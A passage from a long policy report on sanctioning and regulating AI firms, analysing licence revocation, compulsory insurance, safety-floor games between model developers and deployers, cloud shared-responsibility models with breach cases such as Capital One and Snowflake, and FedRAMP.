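The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the developer chooses the basic one because it can't lose more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give it a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes. That is right for the advanced one, because if a court accepted it as reasonable care, the developer would escape liability and pay $50 million instead of $60 million. But the comprehensive programme costs $200 million even if it guarantees that the developer escapes liability, so a developer that cared only about money would still choose the basic one over it and accept the risk of bankruptcy.

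Revocation doesn't solve this if the $5 billion already includes the value of the developer's authorization, because the developer's owners would lose that value in bankruptcy anyway. Revocation can even hurt the victims, because it destroys part of the firm's value that damages would transfer to them. If the authority closes a small deployer before the injured patient has collected damages, the firm may have little left to pay.

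Compulsory insurance works better, provided the insurer can see how careful the firm is. An insurer that only covered its costs would charge the clinic $500,000 a year for full coverage without a pharmacist and $300,000 with one, so the clinic would hire the pharmacist. If the insurer can't tell whether the pharmacist reviews the doses, it has to charge the same either way, and the fully insured clinic has no financial reason to pay for the reviews.

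The insurance has to be compulsory because poor firms have little reason to buy it. If a firm with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of cover, 70 percent of the premium pays for losses the firm would never have borne. Authorities can instead require minimum assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may exclude poor firms whose work is worth the risk.

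Another option is to charge firms for the risk before anyone is hurt. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell considers a factory with $100,000 of assets and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. It couldn't pay for the harm, but it could pay a tax of $10,000, the expected harm. To set a similar charge on AI products, the authority would need to know each product's failure rate and how much each safeguard lowers it. Direct safety rules also require knowledge that regulators may lack. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally best, since some firms will escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

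### New names and indispensable firms

Revocation deters owners less if they can start again. Suppose the small deployer's owners can spend $200,000 to form a new company, get a new authorization and win back their customers. Losing the old authorization then costs them $200,000 rather than $2 million. Similarly, the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that dismissal doesn't deter a worker who can immediately find an equally good job.

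In parts of the AI supply chain, a banned firm may be able to return under a new name. An integrator often needs only a cloud account, and the cloud company may not notice who is behind a new one. To prevent re-entry, an authority or supplier would have to apply the ban to the people who ran the old company and to the product they sold. It could also require a deposit in advance, which the firm would forfeit after a serious violation even if it later changed its name.

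A large firm can be hard to sanction because the public depends on it. If revocation would shut down hospitals and banks, the authority may decide after an accident that revocation would do more harm than the accident did. A firm that expects this will treat *q* as close to zero.

The usual example is Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In June 2002, an American jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice after staff destroyed documents about its client Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies by the end of August. The authorities had brought down a firm that many companies relied on, and when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, it was too late to save the business.

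Andersen's collapse left four large auditors, which made losing another more harmful. When one of them, KPMG, admitted to tax shelter fraud in 2005, prosecutors accepted $456 million and outside monitoring instead of seeking a conviction.

A small chance of revocation may be enough to deter moderate harms. But for the developer with a $5 billion authorization, the chance must be 20 percent for a $1 billion harm, and even certain revocation is too weak for harms above $5 billion. An authority's reluctance to act therefore matters most for the worst accidents. Narrower sanctions, such as the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, are more credible threats.

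### What licence sanctions have done in practice

The clearest evidence that people take more care when they might lose a licence comes from drivers. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2011) uses data from Quebec's public insurance plan. In Quebec, traffic violations add points to a driver's record, and too many points lead to suspension. Careless drivers collect more points, so comparing drivers with one another could suggest that points make people drive worse. The researchers instead followed drivers over time and found that they became more careful as they came closer to losing their licences.

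Quebec also began basing insurance premiums on points in 1992, which reduced the frequency of violations by 15 percent. That figure measures the effect of a money penalty on drivers who already faced suspension, so it doesn't show that suspension works better than money. Pinquet and colleagues used it to estimate the monetary equivalent of a suspension, which is the quantity *V* in the revocation formula. Pulido and colleagues (2010) found that Spain's 2006 points system reduced road deaths by 14.5 percent.

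These results apply only partly to AI firms. A driver commits small violations often enough to learn from them, can count the points that remain, and can't escape a suspension by taking on a new identity. A model developer may have no serious accident for years and then cause an enormous one. Still, the Quebec result supports a system in which smaller failures bring a firm visibly closer to suspension.

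Evidence about organizations is less encouraging. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of small organizations that ran nursing homes. They compared the executives' expectations about detection and punishment with the homes' compliance with quality standards, measured from both the executives' own accounts and official records. Homes complied somewhat better when their executives thought detection was more likely. The executives' expectations about the likelihood and severity of punishment did not explain compliance, and neither did the total loss they expected from all available sanctions. The study covered a narrow range of sanctions and did not isolate licence loss, so a threat to close the business might work differently. Still, a nursing home is much more like the clinic than a driver is, and the model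 predicted that a larger expected loss would produce more care.

ISHN's *Study* (2015), a trade magazine's report on a research review, describes strong evidence from at least three high-quality studies that actual citations and monetary penalties reduce workplace injuries. The evidence that the threat of an inspection reduces them ranged from limited to mixed. By analogy, an AI regulator with a small budget would probably prevent more harm by inspecting often and imposing modest sanctions than by threatening a revocation it rarely carries out.

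## What do model developers do when only deployers are sanctioned?

A regulator that inspects often and imposes modest sanctions still has to choose which firms to inspect. Deployers are the obvious choice because they know what the product is for and see what happens to patients. But the developer builds the model first. If it knows that the deployer must meet a safety standard whatever model it receives, it can free-ride, saving money by doing less safety work itself and leaving the deployer to make up the difference.

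*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) works out when this kind of free-riding makes the final product less safe. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer uses the analogy of a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks.

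### A game with two safety floors

The game has two firms, a developer and a deployer. The deployer also acts as integrator, so it both adapts the model and takes the product to market. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both firms. The developer then chooses its model's levels of safety and performance. The deployer can raise either level but not lower it. Revenue rises with both, and the firms split it in a proportion they have already agreed on. Each firm pays for its own work, and each further improvement costs more than the last. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

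Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this game, a floor on the deployer alone makes the product less safe if it is set slightly below the safety level the firms would have reached without any rule. They also prove that slightly higher floors on both firms can raise safety and both firms' profits. The proofs assume that costs grow with the square of effort and that the firms would have invested in both safety and performance anyway, which excludes cases where work on one makes the other much more expensive.

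A simplified version with safety as the only quality shows how this happens. Suppose the developer raises safety from zero to *b* at a cost of *b²*, the deployer raises it from *b* to *s* at a cost of *(s − b)²*, and the firms split revenue of *s* equally. The developer's payoff is *s/2 − b²* and the deployer's is *s/2 − (s − b)²*.

The calculation starts with the deployer's decision because the deployer moves last. Each extra unit of safety brings it half a unit of revenue, so it stops adding safety when the next unit would cost more than that. With no rule, it adds 0.25 to whatever level the developer provides. The developer expects this and chooses *b* = 0.25, which maximizes its own payoff of *(b + 0.25)/2 − b²*. The final safety level is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

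Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.45 for the deployer alone. The product already exceeds this floor, but the developer can now contribute nothing to safety, because the deployer would rather supply all 0.45 itself than withdraw. The deployer's payoff is then 0.0225 and the developer's is 0.225. The product ends up less safe than before, even though the deployer does 80 percent more safety work.

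| Floor | Developer's level, *b* | Final safety, *s* | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.45 for the deployer | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| 1.0 for the deployer | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the deployer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A safety floor on the deployer alone makes the product less safe if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. In that range, the developer stops its usual work and safety drops to the floor. The drop is largest just above 0.375, where safety falls by a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer would earn less by relying on the floor than by doing its usual work, so nothing changes. Floors between 0.5 and 2.0 make the product safer. Above 2.0, the firms cannot make any money and abandon the product.

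A strict rule for deployers alone can therefore achieve as much safety as rules for both firms. The table has two examples that reach 1.0. But when only the deployer has a floor, the developer contributes just enough to keep the deployer from withdrawing, and the deployer makes no profit. Any further cost, such as a small rise in insurance premiums, would drive the deployer out of business.

With floors for both, each firm earns more than it did without regulation. A voluntary promise from the developer would not achieve this. If the developer raised its level to 0.5, the deployer would do best by adding its usual 0.25 and stopping at 0.75. The deployer would then earn 0.3125 and the developer only 0.125. The developer expects this, so it doesn't make the extra effort. The floors prevent the deployer from stopping there, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device"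 and suggest that it may explain why some firms ask to be regulated. But floors of 0.75 and 1.5 would triple safety while leaving both firms with exactly what they earned without regulation, so firms that lobby for regulation will probably lobby for lower floors.

A developer usually serves many deployers with one model, so a rule for one deployer can affect the others. Suppose the same developer supplies the hospital's software firm and a veterinary app, both with the costs above. Without a rule, the developer raises its model to 0.5 because both customers' revenue depends on it, and both products reach 0.75. With a floor of 0.7 for the medical product alone, the developer does better by lowering its model to 0.25. The medical product then falls to 0.7, and the veterinary app, which has no floor, falls to 0.5. A regulator that measured only medical products would find full compliance and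 miss the larger drop in the veterinary app.

### Can the firms bargain their way out?

An equal split is an arbitrary assumption, and a deployer that has to do all the work might demand a larger share. Laufer and colleagues therefore let the firms choose the split after they learn the floors but before either invests. In 49,686 simulated games with three different bargaining rules, some floors still backfired under every rule.

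The bargain does change who loses. In one example, the floor is 0.49 and the firms choose the split that gives them the highest joint profit. The developer gets about 88 percent of the revenue and in return does nearly as much work as before, 0.245 instead of 0.25. The deployer makes no profit. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. By the same equations, floors above about 0.44 still backfire, compared with floors above 0.375 under an equal split.

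Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring. The paper models one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The developer first invests in safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee for the model, decides how much further training to pay for, and competes for customers. A safety floor on the agencies never makes the developer invest less. It either changes nothing, because the agencies already exceed it, or makes their products safer.

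Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the stylized costs in the earlier game and to its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. The most important difference may be when the firms agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firms fix the developer's share before it does any work, so it earns nothing extra for saving the deployer trouble. Tsoy's developer negotiates after it has invested, so it can charge for part of the training costs that a safer model saves each agency.

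Changing only the payment in the simplified game reverses its result. Suppose the deployer pays a fixed fee, agreed once it has seen the finished model, that splits the remaining gain equally. Without a rule, the developer again chooses 0.25, but the deployer now keeps all the extra revenue from its own work and raises safety to 0.75. A floor of 0.45 changes nothing. A floor of 1.0 for the deployer alone raises the developer's level from 0.25 to 0.33, because a deployer that has to add more safety will pay more for a model that is already safer.

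Whether deployer-only rules weaken developers' safety efforts depends largely on whether a safer model sells for more. A bank that tests several models and negotiates a contract might pay extra for a safer one. A small software firm that pays the list price and can't tell how safe the model is gives the developer no such reward.

Even in Tsoy's analysis, the developer may invest too little in safety. Its training benefits every customer, but it negotiates with each one separately and captures only part of the value it creates. The agencies would pay for more training as a group, but separate negotiations don't produce that outcome. The agencies tend to invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer product takes customers from rivals. A minimum safety requirement for the developer raises total safety or leaves it unchanged, even if the agencies do less in response.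 But if the requirement is too strict, the developer may leave the market.

### Moving liability up the chain

If developers do too little, an obvious remedy is to make them pay for accidents. Tsoy considers two ways a law could do this, either by moving part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer or by creating new liability.

Shifting existing liability from the software firm to the developer changes only the fee. Suppose the medication assistant causes expected losses of $1 million a year and the software firm pays for all of them. A new law makes the developer pay $400,000 of that. The developer raises its fee by $400,000, which the software firm can afford because its own liability has fallen by the same amount. Both firms earn the same profits as before. They also spend the same amount on safety, because any incentive the developer had to prevent accidents already came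 through the fee.

If a developer has to compensate victims for losses they previously bore, the firms gain more from preventing those losses. But the extra cost also makes the product less profitable, so the firms sell less of it and have less reason to invest in its safety. They invest more if safety work can prevent most of the new losses, but may invest less if the losses are largely unavoidable.

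The result for existing liability assumes that both firms can pay and that they negotiate the fee and the deployer's safety work together. If a deployer has only $2 million to meet a $10 million liability, moving that liability to a wealthy developer adds $8 million that the deployer could not have paid. Transferring liability could therefore affect safety most where deployers are small. Firms can also shift liability back to the deployer by contract.

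### When the deployer is the one who has to check

Safety work in these games takes place before anyone uses the product. But in the hospital, much of that work is a nurse or pharmacist checking what the assistant recommends. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies this kind of work through an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one that harms some patients. The expert may consult an AI system and then pay to verify its answer, though the check can miss errors. The developer decides how much to spend on making the system reliable, and the expert cannot see that amount.

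In their analysis, a reliable answer is always right and an unreliable one is right half the time by luck, so a system that is reliable 90 percent of the time is right 95 percent of the time. Hallucinations, answers that seem plausible but have no sound basis, are harder to notice when some are right by luck. A doctor who has watched the system get many cases right can't tell which answers were lucky.

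If the expert using the AI pays for all the harm, the expert has the right incentives to choose a treatment and to check the AI's answer. But the developer has no reason to improve the system, because it pays for none of the harm and customers can't see the improvement. If the developer pays, it invests more in the system, but the expert has less reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability, which corresponds to deployer liability, is better only when getting the expert to check is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough that checks add little, the developer should pay.

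This gives a regulator a reason to change the rule over time, but more accurate AI can also increase the harm from injuries in the meantime. Suppose each wrong dose costs the developer $10,000 for the patient's injury and the hospital $5,000 in reputational damage. A pharmacist's check costs $4 and, for simplicity, always catches the error. If one dose in 1,000 is wrong, a check prevents an average of $5 in damage to the hospital, so the hospital checks. If the developer improves the model until only one dose in 2,000 is wrong, a check prevents only $2.50 in damage, so the hospital stops checking. The average injury cost per dose then rises from zero to $5, more than the check would have cost.

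If people check an AI system's output more carefully, the developer may respond by making the system less accurate. If liability shifts to the developer, experts who care about their reputation may avoid the system, because they expect to neglect the checks when someone else pays for injuries and then be blamed for the result.

The paper also considers a rule that would make the developer liable only if the expert checked properly. This preserves some incentive for both the developer and the expert, and leaves few cases where pure operator liability is better, mostly those where the expert's reputation matters little. But a court would need evidence of whether the expert had checked, for example whether a pharmacist had checked the dose or just clicked "approve".

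### Where the assumptions matter

All three analyses are theoretical, so they identify incentives but don't measure how strongly real firms respond to them. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the game is "not a measure of any existing law". Several of the game's assumptions could change the answer for a particular product.

Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single number that both firms add to. This fits the dose confusion well, since either a better model or a dose limit would have prevented the overdose, but it fits other faults poorly. If the model invents an allergy that the patient doesn't have, a dose limit won't catch it, and the software firm may be unable to correct the model. If a product is only as safe as the weaker of the two firms' work, the deployer can't make up for a developer that stops working on safety. A floor would then force the developer to do its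 part or lose the sale, so it couldn't free-ride on the deployer's work.

The single number also leaves out damage that the deployer does. In the game, a deployer can only preserve or improve the model's safety. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can reduce safety in reality, especially with open-weight models. A rule for developers alone would not cover this damage, which is a good reason to regulate deployers too.

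To free-ride, the developer must also know the floor and trust the regulator to enforce it. When the floor is 0.45, the developer can stop working because it is sure that the deployer will reach 0.45. It is less sure if the deployer has only a vague duty to take "reasonable care", or if the regulator rarely inspects. This uncertainty may reduce free-riding, but it also weakens the deployer's reasons to comply.

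The basic game has only one developer. With several, a deployer could reject a model that leaves it all the safety work and choose a safer one, if it could tell which was safer. Tsoy finds that competition lowers the fee a developer can charge but does not change how much it invests, if deployers find it hard to switch. Open-weight models have the same effect as long as deployers can threaten to switch to them but don't. If deployers do switch, safety generally falls, because the developer's extra training no longer reaches their products.

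### From safety floors to revocation

None of these analyses includes revocation. The two on floors assume that firms comply, so they don't model the penalty for falling short. The third concerns who pays for harm. Applying them to lost authorization requires adding the chance that an authority notices a failure and the value of what the firm would then lose (*q* and *V* in the accident model).

Suppose that in the simplified game, a deployer that misses its floor loses its authorization with probability *q*, after it has paid for its safety work but before it earns anything. Under the floor of 0.45, the developer does nothing and the deployer earns 0.0225 if it complies. If it cheats as profitably as it can, it expects to earn *(1 − q)²/16*, so it complies only if the chance of revocation is at least 40 percent. With floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the deployer, and a developer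 that meets its own, a chance of about 17 percent is enough. The deployer's standard is more than twice as high, but the developer does half the safety work and the deployer has more profit to lose. Revocation is therefore a weaker deterrent under a rule that reduces deployers' profits.

The developer also loses money if revocation stops the product. At a 20 percent chance of revocation under the 0.45 floor, it would contribute about 0.04, just enough to make compliance worthwhile for the deployer. It has less reason to contribute if another deployer can quickly take over the business. A realistic version would need to include how easily each firm can replace the other and how much revenue the developer earns elsewhere. Losing one small medical customer would hardly matter to a developer whose whole authorization is worth $5 billion.

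Authorities also tend to act after harm, whereas the floors apply beforehand. A deployer that meets its floor can still have an accident, and if the authority revokes its authorization anyway, meeting the floor has not protected it. A deployer facing that risk might do extra safety work, insist on a safer model, or leave the market. Its choice depends on whether it can observe the model's faults and whether the authority would excuse a failure that began upstream.

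Finally, the games last for one round, so they leave out the future income that revocation takes away. With more rounds, a developer could also repair its model after the first accident, which may help other deployers' customers more than anything the sanctioned deployer could have done. If the authority could revoke the developer's authorization, the calculation would have to include the losses of every deployer that depends on the model, including those that had met their own floors.

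## What does shared responsibility in cloud computing show?

Cloud computing is a real example of the divided safety work in those games. A cloud company rents out computers, storage and software over the internet, and it publishes which security tasks it performs and which it leaves to customers. The industry calls this shared responsibility. Several very large data thefts have tested it, and they show which firm the authorities punished and whether the provider did more afterwards.

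### Where the line runs

The *Shared Responsibility Model* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) distinguishes security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services, and the customer protects what it puts there. The customer's share of the work depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare virtual server must update the operating system, configure the firewall and secure every program it installs. A customer that rents only storage leaves the operating system to AWS but still decides who may open its files.

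Google Cloud divides responsibility in a similar way. It does most of the security work for finished software such as its office programs, but customers are always responsible for their data and for who has access to it. If a hospital stored patient records there and let the wrong people open them, the hospital would be responsible for the failure.

Google Cloud attributes most cloud breaches to misconfiguration, which usually means that a customer chose the wrong settings, and concedes that it is hard to define who does what after an incident. It responds with "shared fate", which includes ready-made secure configurations and a programme that lets customers show insurers data about their security. This data could help insurers reward precautions like the clinic's pharmacist. But Google doesn't take over the loss, and it describes the programme as help with risks that "you must accept".

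### Versions for AI

Microsoft divides the security of an AI product into platform, application and usage layers. On its Azure OpenAI Service, where customers build products on hosted models, Microsoft supplies filters for harmful inputs and outputs, such as hate speech and attempts to trick the model. These filters would probably miss a wrong dose written in ordinary clinical language. Microsoft recommends that organizations start with finished products like its Copilot, which leave the customer the least to do. This advice helps Microsoft sell its products, but it is also sensible for a hospital without AI engineers.

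The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose founders include Google and Microsoft, offers a more detailed version in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). The framework's main rule is that every task should have exactly one accountable party, even if another firm does the work. The table applies this rule to the hospital case, in which the software firm builds on the cloud company's platform and sells the hospital a finished product.

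| Task | Who answers for it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the base model and documenting its limits | Model developer | Whether the tests must cover doses |
| Fine-tuning on old ward notes | Model developer or software firm | CoSAI's own tables point to different firms |
| Blocking doses above a limit | Software firm | Little |
| Supplying the right patient record to the model | Software firm, or shared with the cloud company | Whether to classify the assistant as a platform service or a finished product |
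| Retesting the assistant after a model update | Probably the software firm | CoSAI has the developer publish changes but lists no retest |
| Training nurses | Hospital | Little |
| Comparing similar errors across customers | Nobody clearly | Who would have to look |

CoSAI makes the developer accountable for fine-tuning in one table and assigns "fine-tuning decisions" to the customer in another. If the model learned an outdated rule from the ward notes, the developer and the software firm could each cite one of the tables to hold the other responsible. The last gap matters more because it can hide a common defect. CoSAI expects cloud companies to monitor how customers use the platform, but they can do that without checking whether the answers are wrong.

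Accountability also shifts from the hospital to the software firm as a product becomes more autonomous. CoSAI holds the hospital mainly accountable if the system only gives information or acts when a person tells it to. If the assistant could enter doses itself within preset limits, the software firm would be accountable for its behaviour. The assistant in the hospital case only gave advice, so the hospital would be accountable for the nurse's action and the software firm for the missing dose limit.

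### Capital One and the optional fix

In 2019 a hacker stole personal information about some 106 million people from the American bank Capital One, which stored it on AWS. The bank had misconfigured a firewall on a rented server. Using a technique called server-side request forgery, the hacker sent the firewall a request that made it contact an internal AWS address reachable only by software on the server. That address supplied temporary credentials, which the hacker used to copy files from the bank's storage.

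The customer was responsible for the firewall, and the provider was responsible for the service that issued credentials. As with the assistant's dose check and its model, a fix to either one would probably have prevented the harm.

The authorities punished the customer, Capital One. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it $80 million in August 2020. According to the OCC (2020), the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud and had been slow to correct the deficiencies. Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) adds that the bank's internal audit had missed "numerous weaknesses". CIO Dive reported that the Federal Reserve gave the board 90 days to submit a plan for improving the bank's controls. Capital One kept its banking charter and could continue using the cloud.

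Customers sued both companies. MLex's *Capital One, plaintiffs suing over 2019 data breach reach $190 million settlement* (2022) describes terms under which Capital One would pay the whole amount. Both companies denied liability, according to American Banker.

In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, the two senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that it knew or should have known about the weakness and that its competitors had dealt with it years earlier. American Banker reported that AWS's security chief blamed the bank's firewall and said AWS gave customers clear guidance.

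AWS changed the credential service in November 2019, a few months after the breach became public. The new version requires software to open a session and obtain a secret token before it can ask for credentials. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that the vast majority of misconfigured firewalls will not pass on the type of request that opens a session. But AWS left the old version switched on by default and called it "fully secure". AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) announced that the new version would become the default for newly released server types from mid-2024, almost five years after the breach became public, though customers could still switch the old one back on.

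AWS wasn't fined, so a fine can't explain the first change. The timing suggests that publicity and political pressure prompted it, although AWS may also have wanted to reassure customers. The delay is easier to explain, because some customers had older software that relied on the original version and would have broken if AWS had forced the change. At first, customers who wanted only the new version had to enforce it manually on each server, which the security blog christophetd cites as a classic insecure default.

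### Snowflake and the second factor

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. Starting in April 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to sign in to its customers' accounts. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Mandiant traced every case it handled to credentials taken from customers, and found no sign that the thieves had got in through Snowflake's own corporate systems. Some of the passwords had been stolen years earlier. The accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone.

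Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that 165 organizations were potentially exposed. The thieves allegedly took data on more than 500 million people, according to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*.

Customers were responsible for their passwords. But Snowflake had chosen to accept a password alone by default, so each customer had to make a choice that Snowflake could have made for all of them.

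Here too, Snowflake's customers paid first. Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay $10 million and Neiman Marcus $3.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025). Snowflake has not escaped the litigation as easily as AWS did. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that a judge let the consumers' case continue, and its *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reports that negligence claims by parents and students in Los Angeles also survived. Those rulings decided only that the claims could proceed. In December 2025, the people suing over Advance Auto's data permanently dropped their claims against Snowflake, according to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs*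 (2025). The wider litigation was still open in mid-2026.

Snowflake made the second factor the default for accounts created from October 2024. It also promised to block password-only sign-ins by November 2025, and presented this as part of a voluntary pledge to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. According to Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*, customers found that timetable too complicated, so the last stage, covering all existing users, would instead run until October 2026.

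Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) says that many customers demand more protection than a password, but customers also won the extra time. The lawsuits may also have pushed Snowflake to strengthen authentication, since dozens were pending before any court had ruled. Like AWS, Snowflake acted quickly where the change inconvenienced few people and slowly where it would disrupt existing customers.

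### When the provider fails

In both thefts the customer had left something undone, but in the 2023 intrusion into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, no customer setting would have kept the attackers out. Hackers linked to China read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had a Microsoft signing key from 2016, which let them forge the digital passes that show a user has already signed in, so a strong password and a second factor were no help. Microsoft had meant the key for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let it work for business accounts too.

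The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts with no power to punish anyone, investigated the intrusion. Its 2024 report concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement contributed to an outage, and had not automated the process. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

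The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed logs. Many other customers could not have detected it. Microsoft promised within weeks to give customers more logs at no extra charge, and after the Board's report it tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. These changes followed public criticism and pressure from a government that was a victim, an investigator and one of Microsoft's largest customers. Most hospitals have much less influence over a cloud company. The government also gave up some of its influence when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

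### What happens if a cloud provider loses federal approval

The United States could revoke a cloud provider's authorization under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). A provider passes one security review, and many agencies reuse the results. A 2022 law requires agencies to presume that the review is adequate. Each agency still issues its own authorization to operate and remains responsible for its data, so a single service may have one FedRAMP approval and dozens of agency authorizations.

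Suppose the hospital belonged to the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and both the cloud company and the software firm had FedRAMP approval. The software firm would have "inherited" the safeguard of locked data centres from the cloud company, so it would not have had to prove that they were locked. Its own review would have covered only what it had added.

If FedRAMP suspended the cloud company's approval, the assistant would not automatically stop. Veterans Affairs would have to decide whether to stop using the service, restrict it or accept the risk while the company made repairs. Agencies considering the service for the first time would lose the review they had planned to rely on. The software firm might have done nothing wrong, but the part of its review inherited from the cloud company would be in doubt, as would the same part of the review for every other product on the platform.

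If a provider's approval were revoked, agencies could no longer treat the review as adequate. Each agency would have to switch providers or use its own assessment to justify staying. Moving a hospital's records and software can take many months, so an agency might keep using the provider after the revocation. The total disruption would depend on how many agencies and products relied on the provider, which has little to do with how serious its fault was.

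This makes revocation an unconvincing threat against the largest providers, for the same reason that prosecutors hesitated over KPMG. Microsoft's services kept their federal approvals after the Exchange Online intrusion. The Board made the milder recommendation that FedRAMP re-evaluate old approvals periodically and hold special reviews after especially serious incidents. A special review is a form of recertification during which the service can stay in use.

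### What platforms can see and stop

A cloud company knows which account sent a request, who pays for it, which model processed it and how much computing the customer used. It can slow an account down, block one model or close the account. It may also be able to read the requests, but contracts and privacy law often restrict that. Microsoft has allowed approved customers with sensitive data to opt out of human review of their prompts on Azure OpenAI, and a hospital is a likely candidate for that exemption.

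These limits affected Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to disable some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The *Guardian* had reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud for mass storage of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the report. It learned of the misuse from a newspaper, but it could then stop particular services and leave the rest of the customer's account running.

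Some proposals would require platforms to know more about their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Identity checks would also make it harder for a banned integrator to return under a new name. They would not have prevented the overdose, because the software firm is a real company with a lawful product.

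A duty to act on reports of misuse fits cases like the Israeli one better, but it can make platforms too quick to cut customers off. Suppose the cloud company earns $20,000 a year in profit from the software firm and faces a $10 million penalty if it ignores a report that proves correct. It would expect to lose money by keeping the account if it thought the report had more than a 0.2 percent chance of being correct. The assistant might be worth far more than $20,000 to patients, but none of that value goes to the cloud company. A rule could reduce the problem by requiring evidence with each report, letting the customer reply, and allowing the platform to restrict one function while it investigates.

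There are two main objections to closer monitoring, and the first is privacy. To notice a wrong dose, the cloud company would need to read the question and probably the patient's record. It would then hold medical information from thousands of hospitals that it currently has no reason to examine. The company would see less private information if it compared error reports after hospitals had removed patients' names.

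The second concerns market power. Cloud companies sell their own AI products, so a platform with a duty to inspect its customers could learn from a rival's use or find safety reasons to suspend the rival. The rival may have few other providers to choose from. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that AWS and Microsoft each had roughly 30 to 40 percent of the country's spending on cloud infrastructure. Giving customers reasons for a suspension and a quick appeal to someone outside the company would help, but it wouldn't stop the platform from seeing their data.

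### What a list of tasks cannot settle

Assigning tasks in advance is useful even when it fails to prevent harm. In CoSAI's example, an attacker tricks a customer service chatbot into revealing personal data. The developer must document the model's weakness to such tricks, the platform must keep customers' systems apart, the firm that built the chatbot must limit which data the chatbot can reach, and the organization using it must classify that data. Each knows what to repair without waiting for the others to admit fault. A court could also use the list as evidence of what reasonable care required, which would make a negligence rule easier to apply.

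But the list is an arrangement between firms, and the patient never agreed to it. The plaintiffs suing Snowflake even use shared responsibility against the provider, arguing that a company that advertises it is jointly responsible with its customers for protecting the data. Regulators can also disagree with the list. The OCC's fine happened to match AWS's division of tasks, but the bank was also the firm that the OCC supervised.

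Legislators can make a division of responsibility binding. BSA points to privacy laws, which give different duties to firms that decide how to use personal data and firms that only process it on instructions. The cloud companies wrote their own divisions, and a provider can leave a task to its customers by making a safeguard optional.

CoSAI leaves penalties, liability and remedies to regulators and contracts. Suppose the list made the software firm accountable for the dose limit, and investigators found that the firm had switched it off. A health authority would know which firm had to restore the limit, but it would still have to decide whether to suspend dose advice in one hospital, withdraw the assistant from every hospital, or do neither once the limit was working again.

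## How does product liability divide the cost of harm?

The injured patient will want compensation whatever the health authority decides about the assistant. One way to get it is product liability, the branch of law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. The EU has settled the question by legislation, but American courts are still deciding it.

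### The EU's revised directive

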